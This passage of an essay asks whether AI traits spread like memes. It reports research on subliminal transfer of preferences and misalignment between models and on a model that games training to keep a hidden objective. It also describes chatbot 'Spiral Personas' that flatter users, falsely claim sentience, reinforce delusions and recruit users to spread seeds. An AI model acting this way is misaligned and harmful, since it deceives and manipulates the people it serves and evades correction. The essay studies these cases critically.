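The effect was fragile. The researchers had trained the students with a standard opening text that identifies the model as Qwen, made by Alibaba Cloud. When they removed this text before asking their questions, the figure fell from 50.4 per cent to 12.9 per cent. The effect also vanished when they trained all the model's parameters instead of using LoRA, a method that leaves those parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. Others have since obtained the effect without LoRA in a small model, so the method isn't strictly necessary.

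Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. A student that learns to imitate those numbers acquires nearly the same shift, which then affects what it says about animals. When the researchers removed that direction from the teacher while it was writing, its students no longer acquired the preference. Different models represent ideas along different directions, so a preference should transfer poorly through numbers from one model to another.

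That fits the original finding, recounted in *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), that a love of owls passed between models built on the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) shows that traits can also pass between models that aren't copies of each other, though far more weakly in its set-up. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97 per cent of students came to prefer the chosen animal more strongly than any student in the comparison group did, and the median rise among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had started from different random parameters and read their training data in a different order, only 19 per cent of students did so, with a median rise of 0.8 points. The gap largely disappeared when students learned from the teacher's word-by-word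 probabilities instead of its text.

A preference for wolves is harmless, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that such studies can't tell whether a student has acquired the preference or is only primed to mention the animal. But misalignment also passes from teacher to student. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained models on one narrow kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice. Such training tends to make a model misbehave on other subjects too. Students that then learned from these models on harmless questions also became misaligned, even when the students wrote all the text and the teacher only rated how likely it would have been to write the same.

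### Is this copying, and is there selection?

Sperber's objection to memes was that people mostly rebuild ideas from what they already know. A student that shares its teacher's base model already has a concept of wolves, so perhaps the numbers only nudge it towards that concept. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a student could also learn something it could not have known beforehand. They taught a teacher model a randomly generated mathematical function, then trained a student on the teacher's word lists and answers to unrelated questions, with every digit removed. The student came to predict 38 per cent of the variation in the function's output, compared with 92 per cent for the teacher and 27 per cent for the best straight-line formula, so the information must have come from the teacher. The student had to learn from the teacher's probabilities, because the text alone taught it only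 the format of the answers.

Students pick up the trait only partially, though. In another of their experiments, a teacher tried to cheat in every game of computer chess, and students trained on its number lists tried in 58.3 per cent of games, against 10.9 per cent for the unmodified model. If each student then taught another and passed on the same share of its extra cheating, the rate would fall to about 36 per cent and then to 24. A trait that fades this quickly will not spread far unless some process keeps selecting the models that show it most strongly.

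The traits in these experiments don't promote their own spread. The researchers choose the trait, and a love of wolves doesn't lead a model to produce more numbers or cause anyone to pick it as a teacher. Some traits do pass on more easily than others. Among the 16 animals that Blank and colleagues tried with Qwen, preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not transfer at all. If companies trained models on one another's output for many generations, the traits that copy best might accumulate whether or not anyone wanted them. That would be the kind of selection Dawkins had in mind, but so far it is conjecture.

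Models may also influence each other just by talking. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026) had models play more than 3,500 three-player games in which they could cooperate or betray each other. A neutral player answered the same personality questions before and after. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama 3.3's score for Machiavellianism rose by 0.36 when one opponent had instructions to lie and do whatever it took to win, but by only 0.06, which could be chance, when all three players were neutral. DeepSeek's score rose by 0.25 with the malicious opponent and by 0.14 without one, so playing the game accounted for much of the increase. Qwen's score fell in both conditions. The team measured only the neutral player, so the results don't show that a player that had changed would then change others.

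### Does inner misalignment need memes?

Dennett gives a good reason to think it doesn't in his 2018 reply to Millikan's challenge. He borrows two terms from the biologist David McFarland. The goal function is what an organism ought to pursue from its genes' point of view, and the cost function is what its machinery actually pursues. Evolution has tuned the cost function to follow the goal function when all goes well. Otherwise, the organism steadily and competently does something bad for its genes. Dennett says this happens all the time, in organisms "from bacteria to buffalos". A newly hatched sea turtle, for instance, heads for the brightest part of the horizon, which used to be the sea but may now be the lights of a hotel.

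McFarland's terms closely match the training objective and the learned objective, and the turtle makes the same mistake as the agent that heads for red objects, even though turtles have no memes. Dennett contrasts such mishaps with the lancet fluke's control of the ant, which is not an accident. To show that an AI's unintended goal resembles the fluke, someone would have to show that the goal took its present form because that form helped it spread. Showing that the goal is bad for people isn't enough.

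An ordinary learned objective has no such history, because it doesn't replicate on its own. It forms inside a single system during training instead of entering from outside. A company may later run thousands of copies of the model, but the objective is copied only with the whole model, like a belief that passes only from parent to child. The number of copies depends on how well the model serves the people who decide whether to copy it. Subliminal learning and shared memories matter because they would let a trait spread without the rest of the model.

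The comparison with genes may also make the danger look greater than it is. Genes help to build a brain, which then learns from other people for decades, and they can't correct it when it learns something that leads to fewer descendants. A learning algorithm scores the behaviour itself and adjusts the parameters that produced it, many thousands of times. Developers can also retrain the model. Askin and colleagues found that training on good examples from almost any single subject and type of task brought their misaligned models' rate of bad answers close to zero.

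Hubinger and colleagues answer the first of these points. After training, what the system does depends on its learned objective, not the training objective. However direct the training was, it could correct only differences that affected the score, and the agent in the maze had a perfect score. Retraining would fix that agent, but only after somebody had seen it walk past a blue door. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a system capable enough to behave well during training in order to keep a different objective. This somewhat resembles Dennett's memes that disable criticism, since the objective would last because it avoided correction, but it would persist in one system rather than spread to others.

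## Do AI systems spread ideas that do not serve people?

In 1990 Dennett wrote that memes still had to pass through human minds, but that "non-human meme-evaluators" might one day choose which ones to preserve. By 2023, in the Tufts Now interview *Daniel Dennett’s Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI*, he was warning that AI would produce "mind viruses" that destroy civilization by destroying trust. He argued that anything that copies accurately and changes quickly can evolve, and that software does both. He compared it to rats and pigeons, which live alongside people although nobody controls their breeding. Blackmore uses the term "tremes" for technological memes that software can copy without any human mind.

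Much of Dennett's alarm doesn't depend on evolution, though. An article he wrote the same year, which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes at length, is mainly about "counterfeit people", AI systems that pass for human. A fraudster's fake video spreads because the fraudster wants it to, and it would damage trust even if ideas didn't evolve. A parasitic meme, by contrast, depends on people or machines passing it on even though it harms them in some way.

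### Spiral Personas

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), the software engineer Adele Lopez describes the best-known possible example, chatbot personas that persuade their users to do things for them, including helping more such personas to "awaken". Lopez calls them Spiral Personas because they write constantly about spirals, recursion and their own consciousness.

Lopez spent almost a month reading hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts on Reddit and a few other sites, without AI assistance. Lopez found almost no cases from before January 2025, a few after that, and a sudden rise at the start of April. Most cases began with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. An update of 28 April that made the model flatter its users came too late to explain the rise, though many people blamed it. Lopez suspects an update of 27 March, and possibly the memory of past chats that OpenAI introduced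 on 10 April.

A typical user reported in April that an AI had woken up, posted a manifesto on its behalf in May, and was working on a project with it by June. Some of these pairs wrote "seeds", which are prompts that other people can paste into a chatbot to produce a similar persona. Others wrote "spores", which are longer texts that preserve a particular persona so that it can continue elsewhere. Pairs also founded online communities and campaigned for AI rights. Lopez tried a few seeds on the newer ChatGPT 5, and about half produced a similar persona.

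Lopez thinks most of the personas are parasitic, mainly because they reinforce their users' false beliefs, including beliefs about the users' own importance. The harm is to users' welfare, not to how many children they have. Most cases did not involve psychosis, some looked harmless, and Lopez says the effects ranged from preventing suicide to causing it. Lopez also considers whether the personas are friends with ordinary wishes or enemies preparing for a takeover, but thinks it most likely that most of the harm is unintended.

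Lopez looked for accounts that fitted a pattern, which can show that the pattern exists, but not how many GPT-4o users fell into it or how many of those came to harm. Lopez lists heavy cannabis use, psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but had no control group to compare these users with. *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Lopez counted about 10,000 cases in 2025 across five platforms. That would be a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, who numbered 190 million a day according to Lopez's post.

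### Copied or merely triggered?

One commenter on the post asked how much of a persona comes from the seed and how much from the model and the user. The commenter compared seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. A prion passes on very little information, because the other protein could already take that shape. If seeds work like this, they only trigger something already in the model, which isn't copying by Boudry's test.

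Lopez reports that the main themes seem to have arisen independently in most cases, and that users were upset to find that other people had the "insights" they thought were theirs. Lopez takes this as a clue to what the AIs want. But if thousands of users can get the same material from the same model without seeing each other's posts, much of the resemblance between those posts can be explained without copying.

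Conversations between chatbots can also drift in this direction without a seed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes 200 conversations in which two copies of the model talked freely for 30 turns. The copies discussed consciousness in every conversation, and often ended by expressing gratitude and spiritual unity. Lopez believes this is the same phenomenon.

Milder versions of the same drift appear in experiments that pass text along a chain of models. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2025), Perez, Kovač and colleagues had each model read a text, write its own version and pass that to the next model. They tracked how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts became. Biases that were barely noticeable in a single step added up, and the texts moved towards particular levels of these properties, more strongly when the instructions were loose. These levels are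 examples of Sperber's cultural attractors, with models in place of people. Such attractors can make a kind of text common even if no version spreads better than its rivals.

One first-hand report supports the other side. A user who says they spent about three months in a trance-like state condensed a persona into a short "personality sigil", and reports that it brought back the same persona in Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, which come from four different companies. Models that reason at length before answering soon dropped the character. This is one person's impression, and they were not a neutral judge at the time. An easy and better test would be to put an arbitrary detail, such as an invented name or rule, into a seed and check whether it appears in the seeds that the resulting personas write. The detail should last for at least a few rounds if the seed is a meme, but would be lost if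 the seed is only a trigger.

### Do the users' beliefs explain it?

In a comment, the blogger nostalgebraist objected to the word "parasite", arguing that people who think they have met a suffering, sentient being will naturally want to help it, and that posting strange texts on its behalf is misguided altruism. Nostalgebraist imagined describing Christianity as a text that infects people and makes them put up large buildings, without mentioning what Christians believe. That description would miss why they spread the Bible.

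Users' own accounts support this. Brooks, a ChatGPT user, told Michigan Public (2026) that he had "fully believed" that the mathematics he worked out with the chatbot had unlocked its sentience.

Another commenter replied that the truth of such claims has basically no effect on how they spread. Personas that claim to be sentient will get more help than those that don't, whether or not any AI is sentient, so they will become more common. Nostalgebraist answered that this is a claim about psychology, since it assumes that people believe such statements and act on them. Without an account of why people pass on one text and ignore another, nobody can predict which will spread.

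Lopez replied that good motives don't rule out parasitism. An ant with a fungus in its brain might feel happy and want to share the feeling, but the fungus would still be a parasite. Lopez also thought that many users acted partly from an inflated sense of importance that the AI had given them. Other commenters doubted that the AI was the source. In their experience, people who fall into these states often felt unrecognised beforehand, and the chatbot only agreed with them.

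Nostalgebraist is right about what motivates the users. Selection could still explain why they keep encountering this particular claim, but only if some versions of the text spread further than others because of their content, which is the same challenge Millikan raised.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore and colleagues studied more than 390,000 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in about a fifth of their messages. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) draws on 43 cases of "AI psychosis" to describe how conversations reinforced delusions. Both samples were limited to people who had already come to harm, so they can't be used to estimate how common the harm is. Also, a delusion hasn't spread to other people if it stays between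 one person and a chatbot.

### Why the route should matter

Lopez treats the persona as the parasite. Douglas argues in *Persona Parasitology* that the replicator is the pattern of text that can live in both models and people, and that the persona is more like a symptom. On this view, a persona may be sincerely kind or distressed and still belong to a pattern that spreads by exhausting its users, so we can infer little about the pattern from how well the persona behaves.

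Biologists expect a parasite's harmfulness to depend on how it spreads. Taking more from the host can produce more copies, but a host that collapses early stops producing them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mild pattern gets its user to post two seeds a week for a year, or 104 in total. A harsh pattern gets ten a week, but its user breaks down or quits after five weeks, having posted only 50. If that user lasted eleven weeks, the harsh pattern would produce 110 seeds, more than the mild one. And if a single upload were enough to spread the pattern, the user's later collapse would not reduce its spread.

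Douglas applies this to four routes:

| Route | What the pattern needs from the user | Harm to the user's welfare that selection allows |
|---|---|---|
| A long private relationship | Continued visits | Low |
| Posting on social media | Enough health to keep posting | Higher, though a visibly ill user persuades fewer people |
| Text that enters training data | One upload | Highest |
| Messages between AIs | Nothing | No limit, but no push towards harm either |

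Douglas makes four predictions from this:

1. Distinct strains will appear within about a year, each suited to its own route and audience.
2. Features that help transmission, such as asking for continuity or AI rights, will persist, while spirals and alchemical symbols drift or disappear.
3. If companies suppress the personas, subtler ones will replace them within months.
4. Very mild and very harmful cases will both persist while the middle thins out. Douglas is least sure of this one.

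Douglas also gives some reasons the comparison could fail. Texts recombine far more freely than genes, companies replace models within months, and an AI, unlike a fluke, can reason about what to try next.

### The test due in late 2026

Douglas wrote that if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. Nobody appears to have published a test of this by early December. A test would need a sample of personas from several platforms, sorted by route, and some measure of harm to their users.

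*A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) retells a report in *The Verge* that describes much the same mixture of mystical force, hidden physics and AI rights that Lopez found a year earlier. This similarity is weak evidence of uniformity, because the report relies on Lopez's research and may describe the same cases. Brinsa adds that many of the accounts drew little or no engagement, and that some believers seemed to be writing for future training data. A meme that almost nobody reads isn't spreading well among people. Douglas allowed for this too, since a pattern that stays rare goes through few generations and has little time to split into strains.

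OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model that started most of the cases, from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it within days after users protested, and withdrew it again in February 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in October, in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), that the oldest version offered to software developers would close on the 23rd, with others still available. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) lists GPT-4o among the models due to shut down in January 2027.

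This could have been a useful natural experiment. If the personas depended on GPT-4o, new cases should have stopped appearing after February, whereas if the seeds carry them, new cases should have continued on other models. Lopez saw activity decline in August 2025 but also found new cases after the first withdrawal. No comparable count exists for 2026. The campaign to save GPT-4o was still running in October, when one supporter asked OpenAI to publish the trained model so that others could preserve it. But he praised its grasp of jokes and tone, so he may have missed a product he liked without being influenced by a parasitic persona.

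### When machines choose what spreads

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that cultures have always needed living people to carry them on, which has set some limit on how badly they could treat people. According to the paper, this limit weakens as AI systems write, select and read more of what circulates. Cultural patterns can then spread because machines copy them easily, even if no AI intends harm.

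The argument shows that a safeguard could weaken, but it doesn't show that culture would then harm people. Ideas that suit machines might be merely dull or useless. People still choose much of what they read, and companies can change what their models promote.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where humans could only watch, gave an early glimpse of such a culture when it opened at the end of January 2026. Hyde (2026) reports in *Prophet bots* that within four days it had 1.5 million registered accounts, over 62,000 posts and more than 2.3 million comments. The agents seemed to have founded a religion, Crustafarianism. But on those figures, at most one account in 24 had written a post. A person can also tell an agent what to write, so a popular post may not show what agents would pass on without human direction.

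### The belief that AI should replace us

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) discusses successionism, an idea that people spread about AI. It holds that AI replacing humanity would be good, heroic or at least inevitable. Kulveit thinks it spreads because it relieves an inner conflict. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could end in catastrophe, yet they want to see themselves as good. Others dread becoming obsolete, or don't want to be on the losing side of history. The story that AIs are our children and rightful heirs removes all of these discomforts.

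Kulveit doesn't think anyone had to design the successionist story. People recombine existing ideas, such as disgust at human cruelty or the extension of moral concern to new kinds of beings, and the combinations that soothe people best get repeated. Chatbots may help spread the story, because personas that claim consciousness and rights make a softer version of the same case. Kulveit expects the pressure to be strongest among people close to AI development, which a survey could test. He supports his account with quotations from well-known successionists, which show that the view exists but not why people hold it.

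Relief alone can't explain why some people become successionists, since other beliefs also provide it. He himself notes that people more often calm themselves by saying that the risk is low, or that it is better for the good side to build AI first.

The way a belief spreads does not show that it is false. Kulveit sets the truth of successionism aside at the start, but later calls it "false and dangerous" and leaves his reasons to an appendix. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that one could write much the same post about AI safety, and that it is bad form to explain opponents' views psychologically before answering them. Another reader wondered whether expecting doom is itself comfortable, since further bad news then hardly hurts. Kulveit conceded that he had similar concerns about beliefs in doom. He defended his choice of example by saying that successionism does not predict anything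 or help people cooperate, and that almost no philosophers endorse it. That is a reason to look for some other cause of its spread, but it already assumes that the arguments for successionism are poor, which has to be shown by answering them.

Successionism is also a poor fit for the definition of a parasitic meme. If Kulveit is right, it makes the people who hold it feel better, and the harm would fall on everyone else.
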